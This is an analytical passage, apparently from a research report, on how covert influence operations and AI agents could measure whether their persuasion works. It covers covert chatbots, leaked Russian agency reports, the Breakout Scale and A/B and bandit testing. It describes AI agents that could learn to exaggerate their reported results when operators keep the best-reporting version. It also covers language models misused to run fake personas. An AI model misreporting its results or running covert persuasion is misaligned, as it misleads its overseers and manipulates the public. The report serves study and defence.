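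The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April and late October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used lists that Twitter later released to pick out the Russian ones. They checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views or votes differently from everyone else. They could tell which posts had reached someone's feed, but not which ones the person had read.

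About 1% of the respondents, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. If the operators had compared voters who saw their posts with voters who didn't, they would have found the first group much keener on Donald Trump, and they could easily have mistaken this for an effect of their posts. The posts also competed with many others. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

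Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or votes. They estimated that exposure changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures of people's positions and of how polarised they thought the candidates were.

Eady and colleagues didn't test turnout by itself. They counted abstention only within a combined measure that also included switching candidates and voting for a third party. Their study is therefore weaker evidence on turnout than Schroeder and colleagues suggest when they summarise it as showing no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

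The result is good evidence that the Twitter posts didn't swing large numbers of voters, but much weaker evidence against a small effect. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and the interval doesn't quite exclude an effect of that size. Nobody randomised who saw the posts, so other differences between heavily and lightly exposed people could also hide a small effect. The study covers only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content there.

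Some effects may also have been delayed and indirect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, feeding doubts about the election's legitimacy. Sowing distrust was one of the agency's aims, according to Schroeder and colleagues. An agent that measured only candidate preferences in November 2016 would have missed this effect. If it had noticed the distrust later, it couldn't have told how much came from its own posts and how much from journalists and politicians discussing them.

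### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about causes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly split 3,160 users into two groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 users had a version with hidden instructions to argue briefly against their existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other 1,738 used an ordinary version. The researchers assigned 632 of these to have a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

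Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Eady and colleagues could only have detected effects far larger than the covert one.

Part of the explanation is that people rarely encountered the covert message. About 40% of the users assigned to it never saw it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it typically spent 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But more exposure didn't seem to make the message more persuasive. The researchers used earlier chats to predict which users would give the chatbot the most openings. The chatbot tried to persuade the top third in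 more than twice as many conversations as the bottom third, but the top third were no more persuaded.

The comparison is probably biased somewhat towards open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect straight after the conversation, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the time of measurement. They cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

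An operator without the researchers' survey would almost certainly have missed the covert version's effect on people's opinions. The chatbot's logs would have shown how often it raised basic income, but that count was a poor guide to persuasion. Usage would not have revealed the effect either, because people with the covert version sent about as many messages as everyone else. When asked, they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, but the logs would not have shown this.

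A modest survey wouldn't have done much to show whether the persuasion had worked. Velez and colleagues asked one question about basic income every week and never detected an effect. Their final survey asked three questions of 2,566 people, most of whom had given several earlier answers for comparison. Even so, the effect on the three questions combined was only just statistically significant, and the 1-point shift could easily have been chance. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, was 1.36 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift, the researchers would have needed a standard error of about 0.36 points, which would take roughly 37,000 respondents. At the $10 per person they paid for the final survey, measuring the effect of one message once would cost $370,000.

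The open conversation would have been much easier to evaluate. A survey of about 80 people per group can usually detect a 21-point effect. Even without a survey, the operator would have had the transcript, in which some users might say they had changed their minds. Such statements are more informative than silence, though people also concede a point to be polite or to end an argument.

Large effects from open conversation aren't limited to basic income. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Operators have difficulty getting people to have these conversations. Velez and colleagues ran their experiment in the months before the 2026 midterm elections, but only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform were about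 the elections.

### When persuasion ends in an action

Persuasion doesn't always aim at a belief. A charity wants donations, a campaign group wants signatures and a shop wants sales, all of which they can count. How closely this feedback resembles a scammer's depends on whether the operator can see the result and how often it would have happened anyway:

| Result the operator wants | Can the operator see it? | Does it happen anyway? |
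|---|---|---|
| Large payment to a stranger | Yes | Almost never |
| Donation or signature | Yes | Sometimes |
| Purchase from a well-known shop | Yes | Often |
| Changed opinion or vote | Only by asking | Often |

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, some people talked to an AI that encouraged them to give. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, and a comparison group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with that group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

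For a fundraising agent, a donation is nearly as good a signal as a scam payment. It arrives within minutes, follows a single conversation, and can be observed without asking people about their beliefs. It also matters less if the persuasive effect fades. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on giving, but the charity still had the first donation.

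The agent still needs a comparison group to tell how much of the money it caused people to give. Suppose people who had the unrelated chat gave 40 pence on average. The AI would then collect about 61 pence per conversation, nearly three times what it had caused. The canvassers would collect about 47 pence, most of which people would have given anyway. If people were randomly assigned to the AI or a canvasser, raw totals would be enough to show that the AI raised more than the canvassers, but not whether either was worth its cost.

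A donation or signature also doesn't show that someone's beliefs have changed. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

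The AI affected signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, and attitudes mainly among people who didn't. An agent that learned only from signatures would therefore get better at mobilising supporters and might learn nothing about winning over opponents. The evidence that the two effects are unrelated is limited, because the first experiment compared only 15 versions of the AI and the second only eight. A modest link could exist, but an agent couldn't safely use signatures to judge whether it had changed people's minds.

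## How do influence operators judge their own results?

Influence operators mostly count things they can show to whoever pays them, such as comments posted, views, and news stories about their work. Leaks and AI companies' investigations have made some of the operators' internal reports public. These reports contain many large numbers but very little evidence that anyone changed their mind.

### The Social Design Agency's numbers

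The best-documented operator is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that runs influence operations for the Russian presidential administration. In its best-known campaign, Doppelganger, the agency copied the websites of newspapers such as the *Washington Post* and planted a pro-Russian story in each copy. In 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists about 3,000 of the agency's files, and a second leak of 73 files followed in 2026. Most of the newer files carry no company logo, but Baker and Bengani (2026) report in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* that European officials and researchers believe they are genuine.

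The agency's simplest measure is output. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes an internal report claiming that the agency's bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The agency also claimed 39,899 pieces of social media content, including 4,641 videos. Managers set quotas, and one project aimed at Germany and France called for 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), the historian Thomas Rid, who examined the files, explains that staff usually took a screenshot of each comment as soon as they had posted it. The screenshot proved to a manager that the comment existed, but it was taken before anyone had time to react.

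Some targets in the 2024 files are closer to what the Kremlin wants. Under one list of "key performance indicators", a German project would count as a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) reached 20% in the polls. Another target was for 55% of Germans to be unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory in Ukraine. In France, the agency wanted the far-right National Rally at 20% and more than 44% of people unwilling to make that sacrifice.

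Polls at least measure opinions, but meeting these targets doesn't show that the campaign caused the result. The AfD could reach 20% because of inflation, immigration or an unpopular government, and the agency would still meet its target. Polls are also too imprecise to detect a small effect. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 20% is about 2.5 points in either direction, which could easily hide any support that online comments had added.

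After the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the agency's analysts noted the seats gained by right-wing parties and declared "a serious success of the campaign in social networks". They were more cautious about how much the gains would help Russia, pointing out that Italy's right-wing prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, strongly supports Ukraine. Far-right votes were therefore only a proxy for the Kremlin's goals of less Western aid to Ukraine and fewer sanctions on Russia.

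The 2026 files include assessments of individual false stories. One story was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. According to Baker and Bengani, the agency counted 86 million views, including 10 million from 19 "project contractors" who shared the story. Another story, that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in France, got 10.6 million views, including 2 million through 17 contractors. Separating out the contractors' views makes these figures more useful than a raw total. But a view doesn't show whether the viewer believed the story, and bots can inflate the count.

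In a leaked chat, one participant noted that Pashinyan had been forced to refute the villa story. Pashinyan then won the June 2026 election decisively. He might have won by more without the story, so the result doesn't prove that it had no effect. But the agency couldn't have used the story's views or his denial to predict how Armenians would vote.

The agency's plans for this year mostly go back to output targets. *Projects 2026*, a translated planning file from the second leak, sets monthly targets such as 540 videos for France and 2,000 social media messages that push chosen narratives. One project also calls for a monthly analysis of how narratives spread, but none of the targets concerns what people believe.

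### Exposure as a selling point

Outsiders exposed Doppelganger almost as soon as it began in 2022, and the agency behind it used the publicity to impress its funders. One of the agency's spreadsheets lists 163 press reports about its work. In some internal reports, staff boasted about being exposed before they gave any figures on their work. They also made a promotional video for the presidential administration. Its first sentence mentions the exposure and the name Doppelganger, which the people who exposed the campaign had given it.

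Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. A list of Western articles calling the agency a threat might impress an official in Moscow even if no German voter had believed any of its fake stories. The agency could then ask for more money, and its next campaign would give journalists more to write about.

Rid thinks the coverage still had a real effect, because it made a company of about 100 people seem powerful and fed public fear of Russian influence. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, quote a message in the 2026 files that describes a similar aim. Its writer argues that the more influence campaigns Russia joins, the stronger its image as a global power. For an operator with that aim, press coverage is part of the outcome. But a contractor that has attracted a lot of coverage also has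 good reason to tell the client that publicity was the aim.

Operators also used media coverage to judge an operation with a different aim. In September 2025, operatives left severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that the group behind the attack wanted to incite religious intolerance and destabilise France and Germany. The internal report on the operation contains a boast of wide coverage in world media and ends with a long list of news articles. The articles show that people heard about the attack, but they don't show whether Muslims and other French people came to trust each other less.

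Rid warns that the files can't be used to establish how effective the agency was. Its staff often amplified arguments that Americans or Germans were already having, so it is very hard to isolate the agency's own effect. Staff also claimed credit without good evidence. For example, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports that in the 2024 records they credited the agency with creating a meme about Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and that got 86,000 reshares. Even if the agency did create the meme, much of its audience came from Musk sharing it.

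### Paid to report success

The Social Design Agency assessed its own work, and its funding depended on impressing the people who read the assessments. In that arrangement, the people who know most about an operation's effects also gain most from exaggerating them. Suppose ten events in a month suit the client, and the contractor caused one of them. A client who can't check will probably prefer a dishonest contractor who claims all ten over an honest contractor who claims a single event, and will also draw the wrong conclusions about which methods work.

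Rid recalls that people who ran influence operations in the Cold War overstated how easily they could show an effect, and later admitted that they had done it for money and promotions. Private firms also have a financial incentive to exaggerate when they look for clients. In OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, undercover reporters recorded sales pitches by Team Jorge, a group that claimed to have worked on dozens of presidential elections and charged millions of dollars. The reporters verified that the group could get into politicians' messaging accounts and run campaigns through fake accounts, but this doesn't show that it changed how anyone voted.

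In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation it named "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The operators worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports on their work for an unidentified superior, and much less to produce propaganda. They sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that nobody can take the operators' claims of impact "at face value".

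### Would an AI agent report honestly?

An AI agent that ran the accounts itself might have less reason to exaggerate its results, because it has no salary or promotion to protect. It could record every post, subtract the views that came from its own accounts, and show which events it had nothing to do with. A client with access to those records could catch the crudest false claims.

But the client may never see the records. A contractor who runs the agent still decides what to pass on and still needs the contract renewed. The contractor can also mislead the agent. A language model that drafts a report from an employee's notes usually can't determine which of the events in them the employee caused. The Dark Clark operators used an AI model to write their reports, which still contained false claims of credit. OpenAI's findings don't establish whether ChatGPT added to the exaggeration.

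The agent could also learn to exaggerate. If an operator keeps whichever version of an agent reports the best results, a version that overstates its results will beat an equally good one that reports accurately. *The Verification Horizon* describes the same danger in training coding agents.

Even an honest agent would often report that it doesn't know whether it changed anyone's mind. A contractor could hardly sell that answer to a client, so it has an incentive to overstate its results. Using an agent removes this incentive only if the client reads the agent's records directly and doesn't reward it for good news. Otherwise the agent has the same incentive and can produce misleading reports faster.

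### The Breakout Scale

Investigators need a measure of success that doesn't depend on what operators claim. The most widely used is the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It ranks an operation by how far its content has travelled from where the operators first posted it. "Breakout" means the content has spread beyond its original community.

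| Category | How far the content has spread | Activity that OpenAI put in this category in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout | China-linked posts on tariffs and technology |
| 2 | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | Breakout on several platforms | |
| 4 | Mainstream media report it | Iranian articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
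| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

The China-linked posts came from one of two groups of accounts that OpenAI described in June 2026. Both groups used ChatGPT to write or edit work reports, as the Dark Clark operators did. The other group, which posted about data centres and electricity prices, probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. The objectives in its reports included building credible accounts, reaching more people and keeping the accounts active for a long time. OpenAI found no evidence that either group's content had spread meaningfully beyond the group's own activity.

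Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI had placed in Category 5. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima, Peru, while posing as the regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland.

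OpenAI ranked this operation above all the others it had exposed because of one politician's reaction. The scale is useful because outsiders can apply it to public evidence, but it measures spread rather than persuasion. An operation can reach Category 5 without persuading any voters, or persuade thousands of people in private conversations and stay in Category 1. The gaps between categories also have no fixed size, so a Category 4 rating doesn't mean an operation had twice the effect of one in Category 2.

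An operation that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 shows the limits of the scale. A firm that sold political influence to clients used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake personas on social media. Claude wrote posts and decided when a persona should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. The operators wanted the personas to stay in contact with people over a long period, not to go viral.

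This operation looks like a failure on the Breakout Scale, but friendly contact over many months might change opinions more than a post that millions of people scroll past. It might also have no effect. Anthropic concluded that investigators needed additional measures for operations that build relationships and become part of communities.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) proposes such measures. Its framework also covers one-on-one conversations with an AI, how well fake personas have become part of a community, and the information contained in AI models themselves. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested would fall under one-on-one conversations, since it posted nothing in public. The Social Design Agency's plans would fall under information in AI models, because the agency hopes to influence what chatbots tell people by filling the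 web with its own reference sites.

The proposal would help investigators notice operations that the Breakout Scale misses, but a count of conversations or friendly replies is still a proxy for changed opinions. To learn whether a persona that spent six months in a parents' group had changed any opinions, investigators would need to know what the members would have thought without the persona there.

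### News stories and official responses

Operators get some signals that are clearer than likes and views, and the best is a story in a real news outlet. It is public and dated, and operators can often be sure they caused it. If they invented the claim, they know without running an experiment that nobody would have reported it otherwise. Scammers can be similarly sure they caused a payment, because people almost never pay them unprompted.

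Rid compares the two main Russian operations of 2016 by asking how the people behind them could have proved their success if nobody had exposed either one. Military intelligence officers, who had leaked emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, could have pointed to extensive news coverage that wouldn't have existed without the leak. The Internet Research Agency could have offered only its social media engagement figures, which weren't very impressive.

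Stories in real outlets also seem to reach more people. Of the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The sample contains only operations that OpenAI detected, and the more successful ones may also have had more money or skill. Still, the pattern fits Nimmo's argument, quoted by Michigan Public (2024) after he had joined OpenAI, that AI makes content cheap to produce but operators still struggle to put it in front of people credibly.

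In the Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", the operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI found almost 100 articles, published or republished by about a dozen mostly small and medium-sized outlets. The comments got few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. An agent in the operators' position would have learned much more from the articles, because an editor's acceptance is a clear result for a single pitch, while a comment that gets no replies may have failed or may have had readers who didn't respond.

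The Social Design Agency also seems to have noticed the value of credible sources. Blau (2026), in *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*, describes internal correspondence in which the agency admitted that its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" that news media could quote. The agency proposed setting up a research institute in Haifa, Israel, to serve as one, at a cost of about $125,000 for the first six months. Blau found no sign that the institute ever opened.

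An influence operation can build a respectable front and still reach few people. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Bitdefender, a security company, notes that OpenAI considered the campaign's infrastructure more elaborate than that of the Russia-linked operations it had disrupted before. But the campaign's typical social media posts got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

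Even a story in a real outlet shows only that the operators got past whatever review comes before publication, and sometimes there is none. One of the seven fake Iranian journalists posted on the US site Daily Kos, in a community section that anyone can join and that staff don't review before publication. NBC News, cited by NPR, found that Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the operation's fake authors. The Middle East Monitor articles are much better evidence that the operation's work could pass as genuine, but neither case shows how many people read it. One outlet that carried the operation's work had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most of them may never have seen the articles, and those who did may already have agreed with them.

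Operators can also easily observe how officials respond, but the responses are harder to interpret. Some of Dark Clark's forgeries spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. A denial shows that someone in authority took the claim seriously, but it may also convince people that the claim is false. In May 2025, vandals working for Russia threw green paint at synagogues in Paris, partly to make the French authorities look unable to stop antisemitism. France's interior minister and the mayor of Paris both condemned the attacks. The condemnations may have drawn more attention to the authorities' failure or reassured people that the authorities cared.

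The Polish politician's reaction to the school event in Lima was more useful to Russia, because it set Poles against Ukrainians. But he was on the far right, and Poles had argued about Bandera for decades. The operators could reasonably claim to have given him an occasion to speak. They couldn't tell whether he would have made the same proposal a month later for some other reason, or whether anyone who heard it thought worse of Ukraine.

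## What can large-scale A/B testing tell an AI agent?

An operator who can't see whether people have changed their minds can still compare messages and keep whichever gets the better response. Schroeder and colleagues project that AI swarms, given sufficient signals, would do this through "millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning messages at machine speed. They also suggest that agents could run thousands of experiments an hour to infer how people intend to vote and which tactics succeed. An AI agent can write a million versions of a message, but finding enough people to compare them on and making the comparison fair are much harder.

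### How an A/B test works

An A/B test assigns people at random to versions of a message and compares the results. The news site Upworthy ran more than 32,000 of these tests between 2013 and 2015 to choose headlines and images. Its editors wrote several headlines for an article, the site showed each visitor one of them at random, and a counter recorded the clicks. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, give the results of one test, for a story about fracking in New York:

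| Subject of the headline | Views | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A last chance to preserve the water supply | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| How readers could help | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| Yoko Ono's role in the campaign | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

Because people were shown headlines at random, only the headlines and luck can explain the gaps. If two headlines were equally good, a gap as large as the one between the first and third would appear in fewer than one in 100 tests. The third headline's lead over the second is less certain, since luck alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 20 tests.

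A careful experimenter decides in advance how many people to include, because stopping as soon as one version is ahead makes it easy to mistake chance for a real difference. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* describes a study of this kind of error, in which 57% of marketers analysed their tests incorrectly. An AI agent could avoid the error by keeping to the number it chose at the start.

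### How many views a million tests need

The sample-size formula for changes in opinion also works for clicks. To have an 80% chance of telling a click rate of 2.0% from one of 2.4%, an agent needs

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0234) / 0.004² ≈ 21,000

viewers for each version. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Click rates to tell apart | Viewers per version | Views for a million two-version tests |
|---|---|---|
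| 2.0% and 4.0% | 1,100 | 2.3 billion |
| 2.0% and 3.0% | 3,800 | 7.6 billion |
| 2.0% and 2.4% | 21,000 | 42 billion |
| 2.0% and 2.1% | 315,000 | 630 billion |

A million tests need billions of views, though not billions of people, because one person can take part in many tests. Upworthy's tests used 538 million views in all. The average version got 3,569 views and a click rate of 1.52%, so a typical test could reliably identify the better headline only if it got about 60% more clicks than the other.

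Most covert operators have much smaller audiences. At a 2% click rate, the Russian-linked content farm's tweet with 57 views would get about one click.

### Bandit algorithms

An A/B test shows losing versions to much of its audience. Suppose an agent has five headlines and 20,000 views, and one headline has a true click rate of 3% while the others have 2%. If it splits the views equally, it gets 440 clicks. Showing everyone the best headline would get 600, but at the start the agent doesn't know which one that is. Statisticians call the 160 lost clicks regret.

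A bandit algorithm reduces regret by shifting views towards the better versions as results arrive. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them wants to find the one that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. One common method, the upper confidence bound, scores each version by adding an allowance for uncertainty to its click rate so far. The allowance shrinks as more people see the version. Each new visitor gets the version with the highest score, so an untried version gets a chance, while one with many views and few clicks soon stops appearing.

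Ye and colleagues used Upworthy's records to simulate both methods. Going by their figures, the bandit got only about 2% more clicks than an A/B test followed by the winning headline. A bandit starts with no information about which version is best, and news goes stale within a day or two. When views are scarce, it can also settle on the wrong version by chance.

A bandit algorithm can start with a language model's predictions. Ye and colleagues trained a small model to predict click rates and treated each prediction as if it were the result of an earlier test. The bandit algorithm with these predictions got 8% to 9% more clicks than the A/B test when views were scarce, and 4% to 5% more when they were plentiful. By itself, the trained model picked the best headline in 47% of tests, compared with about 38% for GPT-4 without extra training. Current models may do better. But the trained model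 learned from thousands of earlier tests that recorded clicks, and few operators have a similar archive that records changed votes.

Bandits also depend on fast results, because each result affects what the next visitors see. Clicks arrive within seconds, but an agent that waited for votes would have shown its message to everyone before the first result came in.

### Lucky winners

Testing many versions at once makes it easier to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of a post, all with a true click rate of 2%, and shows each to 1,000 people. The average version gets 20 clicks, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, but the luckiest gets about 35. Its click rate of 3.5% looks like a 75% improvement, though it is no better than the others. If the agent compared each version with the true rate, using a two-sided test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about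 25 versions would look significantly better than 2% by chance.

Now suppose one of the 1,000 versions is better, with a true rate of 3%. It will get about 30 clicks, which is usually too few to beat the luckiest of the other 999, so it comes first only about one time in seven.

The agent can go wrong here both by choosing the wrong version and by expecting too much of it. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, define these errors precisely. Say that one of the ordinary versions wins with a score of 3.6%. That is 1.6 points above its own true rate, a gap they call the selective winner's curse. It is also 0.6 points above the true rate of the best version, which they call the global winner's curse. The agent's regret is 1 point, because it uses a 2% version when it could have used the 3% one. The three quantities always fit together:

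selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

In their simulations, picking the version with the highest score was the best way to keep regret low, but that score was a poor forecast when the versions were similar. In that case, the best correction was cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to measure it. Berman and colleagues expect most challengers to a well-tested message to bring no improvement, so an agent that keeps testing will often be comparing similar versions.

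The simplest remedy is to retest the leading versions on new people. A version that scored 3.5% by chance will probably fall back to about 2% in the retest. In the example with one better version, the agent could retest the top 100 on 3,800 new viewers each. The better version would reach the top 100 about 80% of the time and, when it did, would pass the retest about 80% of the time, so the agent would find it in just under two-thirds of attempts.

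This retest would take 380,000 views on top of the original million. Two or three ordinary versions would probably pass it too, so the agent would need another, smaller round to tell the versions apart. If the agent skipped both rounds and quickly spread the first test's winner, it would usually be spreading an ordinary post.

### What makes a test fair

An A/B test can mislead, however large its audience, if the versions reach different kinds of people. Random assignment prevents this, but even professionals can fail to notice when it breaks down. Matias (2024), who helped publish Upworthy's tests as a research archive, recounts how an outside scientist spotted that some versions had received suspiciously unequal numbers of views.

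The most likely cause was a cache, which stored ready-made pages to help the site handle bursts of traffic. The cache probably served everybody one headline until the stored page expired, then served another. A test could therefore have compared a headline shown at lunchtime with one shown at night. In a formal correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues estimate that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. It began in June 2013, and nobody reported it to them until about ten years later. Seven research teams then reran their studies without the suspect tests, and their findings held up.

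An operator who posts on social media doesn't have random assignment, because the platform's ranking system determines who sees each post. Two versions of a post from different accounts reach different followers, and two versions posted from the same account go out at different times or appear side by side.

A fair test also needs people in one group to be unaffected by what the other group sees. If someone who sees version A repeats it to a friend who saw version B, the friend's response reflects both, and the versions' effects will look more alike than they are. Influence operators want people to pass their messages on, but messages that spread well are harder to test for this reason.

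Agents can also contaminate their own results. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 language-model agents, 10 of which promoted a political candidate to the other 40. When the promoters could identify their teammates, 96% of their re-shares went to one another's posts, up from 82%. One promoter's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it, so it was counting its own side's activity as a sign of success.

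In another version of the simulation, the promoters also reviewed their engagement figures every five rounds and voted on a strategy. The other 40 agents re-shared each of the promoters' posts 1.19 times on average, compared with 1.02 when the promoters knew only who their teammates were and 0.75 when they didn't know that either. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the audience became no more diverse. The improvement might have come from the figures or from having an agreed plan. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, with simulated users, so this is weak evidence that engagement data would help a real campaign.

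A test result is also useful only if the audience stays much the same until the agent uses it. A post that wins a test on Monday may do badly on Thursday if a scandal breaks in between. Speed helps a swarm because a result that arrives within an hour has had less time to go out of date.

An agent that writes to people individually can meet these conditions much more easily. A scam agent chooses which opening message each stranger gets, and the strangers rarely know one another. A covert chatbot has the same advantage, and Velez and colleagues randomised their users without difficulty.

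### Tests on advertising platforms

Paid advertising gives operators more control than ordinary posting, because companies such as Meta and Google provide testing tools. These tools randomly decide which ad each user is eligible to see, and the platform's delivery algorithm then picks which of the eligible users see it. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains that, even during a test, the algorithm sends each ad to the people it expects to respond to it. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

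Braun and Schwartz observed in 2018 that the algorithm showed different ads to different mixes of people. They were helping the City of Detroit to recruit staff, and tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, but only 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. This difference is small, but the groups could also differ in ways other than gender. The algorithm also uses information that advertisers never see and so can't correct for.

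With invented numbers, Braun and Schwartz show how this can make the weaker ad win. Their audience consists of "Poets" and "Quants", and the figures for lift measure how much extra response an ad causes:

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are Quants | 42% | 74% |
| Average lift in the test | 20 | 24 |

The words ad works better on both groups, but the advertiser sees only the bottom row, where the numbers ad wins. It wins because the algorithm shows it mostly to Quants, who respond more strongly to either ad. If both ads had gone to the same mix of people, with 57% Quants, the words ad would have won by 23 to 20.

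Divergent delivery is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, and they had user data that outsiders can't get. They compared the viewers of different versions of an ad on dozens of characteristics, and 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap.

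They also checked 3,204 of Meta's lift tests, which compare people who are eligible to see an ad with a random group who aren't. Only 0.16% of the differences in those tests were that large. A lift test is therefore a sound way to measure the effect of one ad. Comparing the lift of two ads has the same problem as before, because each lift is measured on a different set of people.

Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is deliberate and useful, because it lets advertisers see how each ad will perform when the algorithm chooses the audience. That is right for an agent that will keep running the same ads on the same platform. But an agent that wants to know which message is more persuasive could be misled, and might then use the weaker message everywhere else. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B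 tests* that marketing researchers often make a similar mistake when they treat these tests as true experiments.

Advertisers can reduce divergent delivery by closely matching the settings of the versions they test. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of it in closely matched tests, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest standard. The researchers found 17 more by searching two years of records.

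*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) tested the effect of social media comments in a field experiment. The researchers launched all their ads together with equal budgets and tried to show each person an ad only once. They also spent enough over several weeks to reach nearly everyone in the area they had chosen, which left the algorithm little influence over who was included. A covert operator could do the same only by spending heavily through an advertising account that the platform can inspect.

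### What campaigns learn from surveys

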